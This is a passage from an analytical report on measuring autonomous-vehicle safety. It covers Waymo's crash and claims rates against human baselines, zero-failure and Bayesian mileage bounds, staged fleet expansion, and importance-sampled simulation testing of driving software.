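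That gives Waymo 1.28 crash involvements per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In seven Waymo crashes, injuries were of unknown severity or could not be confirmed. If all seven were counted as injury crashes and the human crashes with unknown outcomes were left out, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 72% below the human rate.

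The result depends heavily on the judgement about reporting. Waymo had 372 crashes without a human driver. If the researchers had counted them all, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, or 83% higher than the police-reported human rate. If they had counted only the 25 definite cases, it would have been 88% lower, so including the "maybe" cases was a cautious choice. They also found signs of police involvement in 68% of the definite cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, which supports their judgements.

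Jang later gave a language model a written rule for the same task. On a similar set of crashes, the model labeled 26.8% yes or maybe, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the overall difference would shrink from 68% to about 61%. A different reader would change the size of Waymo's advantage but probably wouldn't reverse it.

The city results are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure comes from 25 crashes. Accounting only for chance in that count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58% lower than the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there.

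Insurance claims data don't depend on what people report to the police. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles that compared third-party liability claims with those of human drivers in the same places. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. The claim rates were 88% and 92% below those for all human drivers. Because there were only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%.

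The Swiss Re researchers also compared Waymo with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. Together with the earlier percentages, these imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, though both figures are approximate because of rounding. Newer vehicles therefore account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

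Liability claims leave out most crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo. This suits an insurer, which wants to know what it may have to pay, but it could hide collisions that Waymo's cars provoke but other people are held liable for.

All three comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Jang, who names no funder or institution, avoided using mileage by asking only what type a crash is likely to be when one happens. He compared federal reports from every driverless operator with a national sample of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Under his broader definition of driverless operation, he had 576 incidents before he removed the minor ones.

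Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because Jang could check the language model's classification against other fields in the reports. He could not do this for the turning crashes, but the model would have had to miss more than half of them for its errors to explain the whole difference.

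Other apparent differences disappeared. Among crashes serious enough to count, the share that happened while backing at first seemed ten times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But these crashes counted only because the driverless car was towed, and companies often tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

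A comparison of crash types cannot show how often a fleet crashes, because the mix would stay the same if a software update doubled every type of crash. Jang's results still agree in direction with those of Kusano and colleagues, because a type that falls by more than the average also becomes a smaller share of the total. A study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), as Jang describes it, fits less well. They matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles and found automation safer in most situations, but with 1.98 times the odds of a crash when turning and 5.25 times at dawn or dusk. Their data include cars with a human supervising, so the finding may not apply to driverless cars, but it is still a reason to look at turning and low light separately instead of relying on the average.

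### Favourable baselines and the RAVE checklist

An operator that chooses its own comparison group has an incentive to choose one that makes its cars look good. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, wrote that a company could count only crashes in which it was more than 51% at fault, count only paid insurance claims, or compare its driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes harder ones. He added that the human rate is difficult to determine because it varies so much with circumstances.

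Researchers have tried to limit this freedom with the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which sets out good practice for comparing the crash records of driverless cars and people. Analysts should reconcile the different reporting rules, match the human data to the fleet's driving as closely as the data allow, and give results as crashes per mile. Waymo describes the checklist as a consensus and says it is on its way to becoming an international standard. Kusano and colleagues published an assessment of their own study against each requirement, so readers can look up which choices they made and why.

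This answers two of Koopman's examples fairly well. Waymo's crash comparisons include every qualifying crash regardless of fault, and the location weighting prevents it from comparing its driving on easy streets with human driving on hard ones, at least within a city. Waymo also publishes the human crashes and miles for each map cell, so a critic can build another benchmark and rerun the comparison. For some outcomes, including fatal crashes, it published human benchmarks before its fleet had driven enough miles to use them, so it cannot easily change those benchmarks after seeing the results.

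The checklist protects less well against a poorly chosen question. An analyst could follow all of it and still compare the fleet with average drivers when the public cares about careful ones. The checklist is also not wholly independent of the industry, since Scanlon led the work on both it and Waymo's benchmarks. And it cannot make a company publish its mileage.

Still, the choice of baseline probably does not explain all of Waymo's advantage. An analyst could leave out San Francisco, remove the correction for unreported injuries, and lower the human rate by another 20% to allow for newer cars. All three choices are unfavourable to Waymo, and together they would bring the human rate to about 1.36 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate outside San Francisco is 0.68, half of that. This is only a rough test, because the 20% comes from insurance claims and may not carry over exactly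 to crashes. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on similar streets, but the margin could be 50% or 80%, depending on choices about which reasonable people disagree.

### Using human rates to predict software failures

An analyst might also use the human crash rate in a city to predict how often a driverless fleet will crash there. This works much better for some types of crashes than for others.

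Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle rear-end collisions, human drivers hit the car in front 0.43 times per million miles and were hit from behind equally often. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 22 crashes of each type over Waymo's 50 million miles. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 13 times, but the difference from the human rate is not statistically significant. Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front only twice. The human rate was therefore a tolerable estimate of how often other drivers would run into Waymo cars, but far too high an estimate of how often Waymo cars would run into others.

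Data from human drivers are useful for estimating how often a car will meet a situation, because people brake suddenly, run red lights and step into the road whether or not the car approaching them has a driver. If such events are twice as common in a new city, the software will probably face them about twice as often there, but how often it mishandles them has to be estimated separately.

Even the ranking of cities differs between human drivers and Waymo. Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times the injury-crash rate of those in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate in San Francisco is only 1.2 times its rate in Phoenix. Los Angeles has the highest Waymo rate of the company's five cities but the second-lowest human rate. Some of this is chance, especially in the smaller cities, but an analyst who reduced each city's human rate by 82% would have predicted about 1.2 crashes per million miles for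 Waymo in San Francisco, nearly twice the true figure.

People and software fail in different ways. Software does not drink or fall asleep, but it can still wrongly predict what another driver is about to do. Driverless cars might therefore prevent fewer than the roughly nine in ten crashes that traffic experts attribute to human error (Carrier Management, 2020). In an IIHS analysis of more than 5,000 crashes, some of the drivers' mistakes were of a kind that better sensors would not remove and that a self-driving system might also make.

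An AI driving system can also make errors that people almost never make. People rarely mistake a coned-off freeway lane for an open one, and when they do, the mistake appears in police data only if they hit something. The human base rate for that error, if anyone had measured it, would be close to zero. No comparison group of human drivers would have led an analyst to expect Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026, because the cause was in Waymo's software.

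## What few or no fatal crashes can show

Fatal crashes are the most important failures to estimate, but they are among the hardest because even a large fleet has so few of them. If a fleet has had none, dividing crashes by miles gives a rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low because a fleet that drove far enough would eventually have one. An analyst can instead calculate the highest rate at which a record with no fatal crashes would still be plausible.

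### The zero-event rule

Under the Poisson model, a fleet with λ failures per mile has a probability of e^(−λ*n*) of driving *n* miles without a failure. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / *n*, or about 3 / *n*

After 30 million miles without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per million miles. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had less than a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a failure.

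This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, because the analyst only wants to know whether the rate is too high. Waymo's exact Poisson intervals leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which would give an upper limit of 3.7 / *n*.

### RAND's mileage estimates

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used this rule to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years, with trained operators at the wheel and no deaths. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in less than three days.

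Americans had 32,719 road deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet must drive this far without a death:

*n* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial instead of using the Poisson model, but for such rare events the two methods give the same answer. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. One death along the way would raise that distance to 435 million miles.

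Their figure of 8.8 billion miles answers a different question, which is how far a fleet must drive before anyone can measure its fatality rate to within 20%. If the fleet has *x* deaths, chance variation in that count is about √*x*, so a 95% interval extends 1.96√*x* on either side. As a share of the count, that is 1.96 / √*x*. Setting it to 0.2 gives

*x* = (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths

At the human rate, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles.

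Kalra and Paddock also estimated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better than human drivers if its true rate was 20% lower. Because the two rates are close, the fleet would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance.

A much safer fleet could show an advantage over human drivers far sooner. If its true fatality rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles, which would put the upper limit on its rate at or below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027 at its mid-2026 pace. Measuring the fleet's rate to within 20% would take longer than for a less safe fleet, because it would still require 96 deaths, which means 44 billion miles at its lower rate.

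Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles without human drivers, but most of those miles came from a service already carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) reported in March that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years. If the company reached its target of 20,000 cars and each drove as far as its cars do now, it would take a little over eight years.

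These distances are based on a fixed, known human fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that this rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. If a fleet takes decades to collect its evidence, the human rate it is compared with may have changed by the end.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and its percentages work out to three crashes in that group through June 2026. So the fleet has probably had at most three fatal crashes, although the group could be missing a case for which Waymo has no police report.

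At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of Waymo's federal crash reports, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of a second car, and the rider died in hospital.

For small counts, the upper limit comes from the same calculation as the one for serious-injury crashes, with 5% in place of 2.5%. One fatal crash gives a limit of 4.74 expected crashes. Over 271.3 million miles, the possible counts give these results:

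| Fatal crashes, if the count is | Estimated rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.9 |

The first row does not apply to the full record, which includes the motorcyclist's death. It would apply to a narrower count, such as deaths the software caused, if there have been none. Even then, the limit would be slightly above the human figure of 1.09, because the fleet is still a few million miles short of 275 million.

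With one fatal crash, the estimated rate is about a third of 1.09, but the upper limit is 60% above 1.09. The fatal crashes alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The serious-injury record is much stronger evidence, with three crashes where human rates would predict about 58. Extending that result to deaths requires assuming that the software prevents fatal crashes about as well as it prevents serious-injury crashes.

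### Involvement, fault and deaths per mile

The figure of 1.09 is an imperfect match for Waymo's record because it counts people killed, while the table counts Waymo cars in fatal crashes. In a hypothetical example, human drivers travel 10 billion miles and have 100 fatal crashes, which involve 150 vehicles and kill 110 people. A single driver is at fault in each of 90 crashes, and pedestrians are at fault in the other ten.

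| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 150 | 1.5 |
| People killed | 110 | 1.1 |
| Drivers at fault in fatal crashes | 90 | 0.9 |

A driverless fleet exactly as safe as these human drivers would have 1.5 cars in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An analyst who compared that with 1.1 deaths would wrongly conclude that the fleet was about a third worse. If the company counted only crashes that its own cars caused, it would report 0.9 and could claim to be 40% better than the 1.5, even though the fleet was no safer than the human drivers.

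RAND's human rate is therefore probably too strict a standard for a count of Waymo cars in fatal crashes. In another way it may be too lenient, because it includes motorcycles, which raise the rate with about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has published human rates of fatal-crash involvement for the areas where it drives, and these would be a closer match than the national average.

Waymo's crash numbers depend heavily on whether they include crashes that weren't Waymo's fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that happened between August 2025 and March 2026 and in which somebody was hurt or an airbag deployed. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them and hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction in 12. In another 12, somebody ran into a moving Waymo. The reviewers thought fault was mixed or unclear in four. They relied mostly on Waymo's own descriptions,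 so this is not an independent finding of fault, but Waymos clearly enter the injury count most often by being hit.

A death can count as a fatal crash for the fleet even when the Waymo had little to do with it. In July 2026, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports Waymo's account that a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. A death in a crash like this would be included because Waymo counts the worst injury anywhere in the sequence of collisions.

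The count can also miss a death that a Waymo helped to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash would not have counted towards the fleet's published rates even if the people in the truck had died.

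### Combining road miles with prior evidence

RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven and the deaths that occurred. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) wanted to include what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. The usual way to do this is with a prior, but a full prior must assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify all those probabilities, which can determine the estimate when there are few or no deaths.

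Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial prior. Let *X* be the car's unknown probability of a fatality per mile. The engineers state how confident they are that *X* meets a safety goal:

P(*X* ≤ ε) = θ

Here ε is the goal and θ is their confidence that the car has met it. They also set a lower limit on the failure rate, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors satisfy these conditions. The method uses the prior that gives the least confidence, after the road test, that *X* is below the required rate *p*.

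Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its probability on just two values. For a test without deaths, one value is the goal ε, with probability θ, and the other is just above *p*, with probability 1 − θ. Each is the most pessimistic choice available. A car that met its goal might be even safer than ε, but then a clean record would count more strongly in its favour. A car that missed the goal might be far worse than *p*, but then it would probably have had a fatal crash already. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the car is good enough is

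P(*X* ≤ *p*) = θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives approximately

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε, the goal, to one-hundredth of that. If the engineers are 90% confident before the road test that the car meets the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 in its favour. The test has to raise them to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9, the test has to raise them by a factor of 171, and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

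Even odds would require 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, but the two results mean different things. RAND's 95% is how often a car that was too dangerous would fail the test, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this particular car is safe enough, given the prior.

Little of the reduction in required distance comes from the goal being so ambitious. If the engineers were 90% confident that the car met a goal of being only five times safer than human drivers, the required distance would rise from 69 million miles to 86 million. Their confidence that the car meets their chosen goal matters much more. The goal does limit what the method can prove, because no amount of driving without a fatal crash will support a claim that the car's failure rate is below ε.

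One death changes the result drastically. The most pessimistic value for a car that met its goal moves from ε down to the floor, because a nearly perfect car would be the least likely to have had the death. The death then looks like overwhelming evidence that the car is at the bad value instead. With 90% prior confidence and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the formula would require about 1.56 billion miles with only one death, compared with 435 million under RAND's approach. With a floor of 10⁻¹², it would require about 920 million. The floor, which has no effect when there are no deaths, therefore becomes one of the most important inputs, and engineers may have little basis for choosing it.

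### What could justify 90% confidence

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting from the history of similar systems. If engineers had verified many earlier systems in the same way, they could take the fraction that later proved free of safety faults over long use and lower it somewhat to allow for weaknesses in the data. Simulated driving without failures could raise their confidence, to the extent that they trust the simulator.

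Driverless cars have almost no such history. Only a few companies have put many of them on the road without human drivers. Much of their software also relies on machine learning, and engineers have no established way to prove such designs correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore see some hope in separate safety subsystems that detect danger and can stop the car, because these can be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods.

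Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, are more doubtful about relying on this for cars on public roads. Dangerous situations in traffic can be subtle, and stopping does not always resolve them, as happened with the Waymo on US 101. They add that nobody can measure a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the car it protects, because the car's main software determines which dangers the monitor has to catch.

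They also give examples of expensive, carefully checked software that turned out to be faulty. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Good development practice alone would not justify 90% confidence in a driving system.

Which crashes count as failures also affects how believable the prior is. If a fleet were in fatal crashes at one hundredth of the human death rate, it would have only about a 3% chance of having one in 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had at least one, so a goal that strict looks implausible for all fatal crashes. Better software has a limited ability to prevent some of them, such as a motorcyclist riding into the back of a car. The goal is more plausible for deaths that the software causes, but the required rate *p* would then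 have to be the rate at which human drivers cause deaths.

### Expanding a fleet in stages

Companies can start with a small fleet before they know the lifetime fatality rate, and use its safe operation to justify a larger one. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much more driving a clean record can support, based on how likely the fleet is to complete that driving without a mishap. The analyst chooses what counts as a mishap, which could be a death, any crash or some other failure.

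Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that a system has no fault that could cause a mishap, the fleet has driven 1 million miles without a mishap, and the analyst wants to know how likely it is to drive another 5 million without one. Success is certain if there is no fault. If there is one, the method again assumes the worst case, which is a fault with about a 70% chance of causing no mishap in the first million miles but only a 17% chance of causing none in the next 5 million. A more serious fault would probably have caused a mishap already, while a milder one would be less likely to cause one soon.

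The clean record raises the probability that there is no fault:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.928

That leaves a 7.2% probability of a fault. If there is a fault, it has a 17% chance of causing no mishap over the next 5 million miles. The probability of no mishap is therefore 0.928 + 0.072 × 0.17, or about 94%. With 92% initial confidence instead of 90%, the fleet could drive five times its past distance with 95% confidence of avoiding a mishap. Bishop and colleagues call that distance the confidence horizon.

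If the number of cars stays the same, two clean months support another ten. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. When a company adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so a fleet that has operated for time *t* can continue for a further time *h*, where

(*t* + *h*)² = (5 + 1)*t²*, so *h* = (√6 − 1)*t* = 1.45*t*

One year without a fatal crash then supports about another year and a half. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a company doubles its production after five years, which shortens the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8. A company that knows this can delay the increase or make it in smaller steps.

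They also describe a cautious start for cars on public roads. With 80% prior confidence in a very low mishap rate, a company could run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. At each step it would have at least 90% confidence of avoiding a mishap. After three months without a mishap, the cars would have driven for 13 vehicle-months, enough to justify running nine cars for another 4.3 months.

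The calculation assumes that neither the cars nor the way people use them will change, which is a hard condition to meet for a company that often updates its software. Past trips must also be a fair sample of future ones, so a summer record cannot support a prediction for winter. The basic version also assumes that the system might have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a simple vehicle in a mine or factory but not for a car in ordinary traffic. For such cars, they assume instead that the failure rate might be very low, but this works only over short distances unless other evidence keeps improving the estimate.

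A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no fault. Bishop and colleagues think it is right to reject the argument if the mishap happens early on. If the goal is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 would be alarming. But in a large fleet, a few serious accidents are likely even if the cars meet the goal, and the method cannot yet account for them.

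Waymo's fleet is already well past the early stage. If it had 20,000 cars, each driving as far as its cars do now, it would cover about 1.07 billion miles a year, almost four times the total recorded through June 2026. At one fifth of the human fatality rate, that fleet would still average two or three deaths a year and have only about a 10% chance of a year without any. Staged deployment still makes sense for such a company, but it needs limits on how often deaths may occur rather than a forecast that there will be none.

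### Larger fleets need more reliable drivers

A crash rate that seems acceptable in a small fleet can lead to frequent deaths in a large one. If a company wants no more than one catastrophic failure in a given number of days, the required average time between failures is

hours between failures = cars × hours driven per car per day × days between failures

A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, log a million hours daily. To average one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, the fleet must go 10⁹ hours between failures. The next table applies the same limit to smaller fleets. It assumes an average speed of 25 mph and six hours of driving a day for robotaxis, which is close to Waymo's current use. The last column compares the distance between failures with the human average of 92 million miles per death.

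| Fleet | Hours between failures | Miles between failures | Multiple of the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 robotaxis, 6 hours a day | 24 million | 600 million | 7 |
| 20,000 robotaxis, 6 hours a day | 120 million | 3 billion | 33 |
| 1 million cars, 1 hour a day | 1 billion | 25 billion | 270 |

At the human rate, the million cars would have a death about every four days. Whether it is reasonable to demand no more than one death in 1,000 days depends on what people want to limit. If the cars had one fifth of the human fatality rate, there would be a death about every 18 days, but that would be 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have over the same miles. For someone who cares about total road deaths, the rate per mile is the relevant measure, and the limit on it need not become stricter as the fleet grows. A regulator or company may still want to limit the total from one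 system, since the public could lose trust in it after a few deaths close together.

The strict limit would also be very hard to verify. The zero-event rule requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one failure in 10⁹ hours. The million cars would need 3,000 days, or about eight years, to drive that many hours, and any hidden danger would have been on the road long before then. A fleet the size of Waymo's in mid-2026 would need about 370 years to collect the same evidence before the expansion.

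Civil aviation similarly requires that the probability of catastrophic failure be no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators do not ask for statistical proof that failures caused by software design faults stay within this limit, and accept evidence that the developers followed high-quality practices. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good development and independent checks that include statistical testing, an approach Bishop and colleagues consider more realistic. Both approaches are harder to apply to driverless cars, because engineers cannot verify machine-learned software in the ways they verify conventional code.

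## Estimating the rate from simulated driving

Engineers can find a dangerous fault from crash records only after cars with that fault have been on the road. They can estimate the failure rate earlier by testing the driving software in simulated traffic, where crashes hurt nobody and many computers can run tests at once.

The simplest method is to simulate ordinary traffic, let the software drive through it, and divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. This is slow because crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on the road. At three crashes per million miles, an analyst would have to simulate about 32 million miles to record the 96 crashes needed to estimate the rate to within 20%.

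### Making rare situations common

Importance sampling shortens the distance. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are on real roads, then counts each resulting crash as a fraction of a crash:

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *W*(*x*) *C*(*x*), where *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of simulated miles, and the sum covers all of them. *C*(*x*) is 1 if the software crashed in mile *x* and 0 if it did not. *P*(*x*) is the probability of meeting that mile's traffic on a real road, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test.

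Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus once in a million miles, and the software hits one such pedestrian in ten. The true rate is one crash per 10 million miles, so observing 100 crashes would take a billion miles of ordinary simulated traffic. If the tester simulates the situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs in ordinary traffic, it comes up about 1,000 times in a million miles and causes about 100 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 1/1,000, so the 100 crashes count as 0.1 of a crash per million miles, which equals the true rate of one per 10 million.

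A mile without the pedestrian has a probability of 999,999 in a million on the road and 999 in 1,000 in the test, so a crash on such a mile has a weight of about 1.001, almost the same as if it were not reweighted.

The weights are correct only if the tester knows how common the situation is. If the tester assumes that pedestrians step out once in a million miles, but they do so once in 200,000, the true rate is five times the estimate. Simulating more miles would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

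### The Driving Intelligence Test

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to whole trips. They designed their method, the Driving Intelligence Test, for outside testers who cannot see how the driving software works.

The test needs simulated people who drive normally most of the time and occasionally make dangerous mistakes. Recordings of real traffic contain too few crashes to show how often such mistakes happen, so the researchers turned to studies of crash causes. These attribute 41% of crashes to recognition errors, such as failing to notice another car, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the vehicle and 7% to sleep. At every moment in the simulator, each vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. These lapses can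 lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

Each type of error starts with a base probability, which the researchers then scale up or down until the simulated crash types match real statistics. They assume that crash frequency is proportional to error frequency:

simulated frequency of crash type *k* = Σ *A*ₖᵢ × *I*ᵢ

*A*ₖᵢ is the frequency of type *k* crashes that error *i* causes at its base probability, and *I*ᵢ is the factor by which the researchers multiply that probability. An invented case with two errors shows how this works, in crashes per 10 million miles:

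| Crash type | Caused by overlooking a car | Caused by misjudging a gap | Simulated total | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Angle | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Multiplying the first error by 0.75 and the second by 1.5 gives 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 rear-end crashes and 1.5 + 4.5 = 6 angle crashes, so both totals match.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the proportional relationship holds only for small changes. For example, if a type of crash happens only when two drivers both make mistakes, doubling the error probability roughly quadruples the number of those crashes. They therefore keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again with the new probabilities, and repeat until the results for the crash types stabilize.

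Simulated traffic could match human crash rates exactly and still be unrealistic, because those rates depend both on how often people make mistakes and on how often others avoid them. If simulated people made half as many mistakes as real ones, and others failed to avoid them twice as often, the crash rate would still match, but driving software tested in that traffic would encounter only half as many mistakes as on real roads.

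The test then makes the simulated traffic more dangerous. At each moment, it multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash with the tested car, and adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes the dangerous manoeuvres of the vehicle with the highest total more likely, while the other vehicles behave normally. The weight at each moment is the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre divided by its probability in the test, and the weight of a trip is the product of these weights. A manoeuvre with a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and a test probability of 1 in 10 has a weight of 1/1,000, and two of them in one trip give a weight of 1/1,000,000.

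The testers cannot see inside the software, so they estimate the chance of a crash from a model of human driving. The test therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for people. A situation that people handle easily but the software does not may appear only as often as it does in ordinary traffic. The estimate is still correct on average, but the testers could run the test for a very long time before finding the fault.

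### A crash every 332 miles

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. They ran it in a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The researchers had tuned the drivers' errors to match crash statistics, so this result is encouraging but is not an independent check.

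Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of one route, with different traffic each time. Its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so this rate can't be used to estimate theirs. Autoware is also an easy case for the method, because software that crashes every few hundred miles would crash often enough in ordinary simulated traffic to measure its rate without importance sampling. It would help more with software that rarely crashes.

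*TeraSim* (2025), which describes an earlier run with the same simulator, reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware and 1.86 per million for human drivers, a ratio of about 2,000. Between the two papers, Autoware's rate fell by 28% and the human rate rose by 61%, so the human rate accounts for more of the change in the ratio. A switch from counting crashes to counting crashed vehicles would raise the human rate by about that much, but the increase may have another cause.

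In both runs, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of having it detect them with cameras and other sensors. The estimate therefore measures how well the software plans with perfect information and leaves out every crash that starts with a failure to detect something.

The test also revealed faults that would not necessarily cause a crash. In one roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck when another car entered, but only when the two cars were in a precise arrangement that a tester would have been unlikely to choose. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped at a green light for a car on the cross street, because its predictions ignored that car's red light.

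### Testing one scenario at a time

Scenario-based testing starts with a list of situations instead of a whole trip. A scenario might be a car cutting in ahead, with a range of speeds and a range of distances. The tester picks values from these ranges and checks whether the software avoids a collision.

Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware 14 tests of this kind, and it passed six. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, but it crashed in 79% of cases where a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed the road outside a crosswalk. That result is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often Autoware would crash on the road, because the testers deliberately chose many hard cases and a real car may drive a long way between them.

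To turn such results into a risk, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the probability of a crash in each scenario by the severity of its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then adds up the products. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use a similar sum for the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario:

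θ = Σ θᵢ × *Op*ᵢ

θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario type *i*, and *Op*ᵢ is that type's share of real driving. Suppose 99.9% of scenarios are routine, with one failure in 10 million, and 0.1% are difficult, with one failure in 10,000. Each group then contributes about one failure per 10 million scenarios. A tester who knew only the failure rates could not work out the total, or see that the two groups matter equally.

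Zhao and colleagues argue that current practice has no statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing or for estimating the remaining risk. Testers often stop when they have covered a set share of the possible combinations of speed, distance and other conditions. But to count these combinations, they have to divide continuous quantities into partly arbitrary ranges. Even complete coverage does not show how often the car will fail on the road.

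*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* offers a more explicit stopping rule. 

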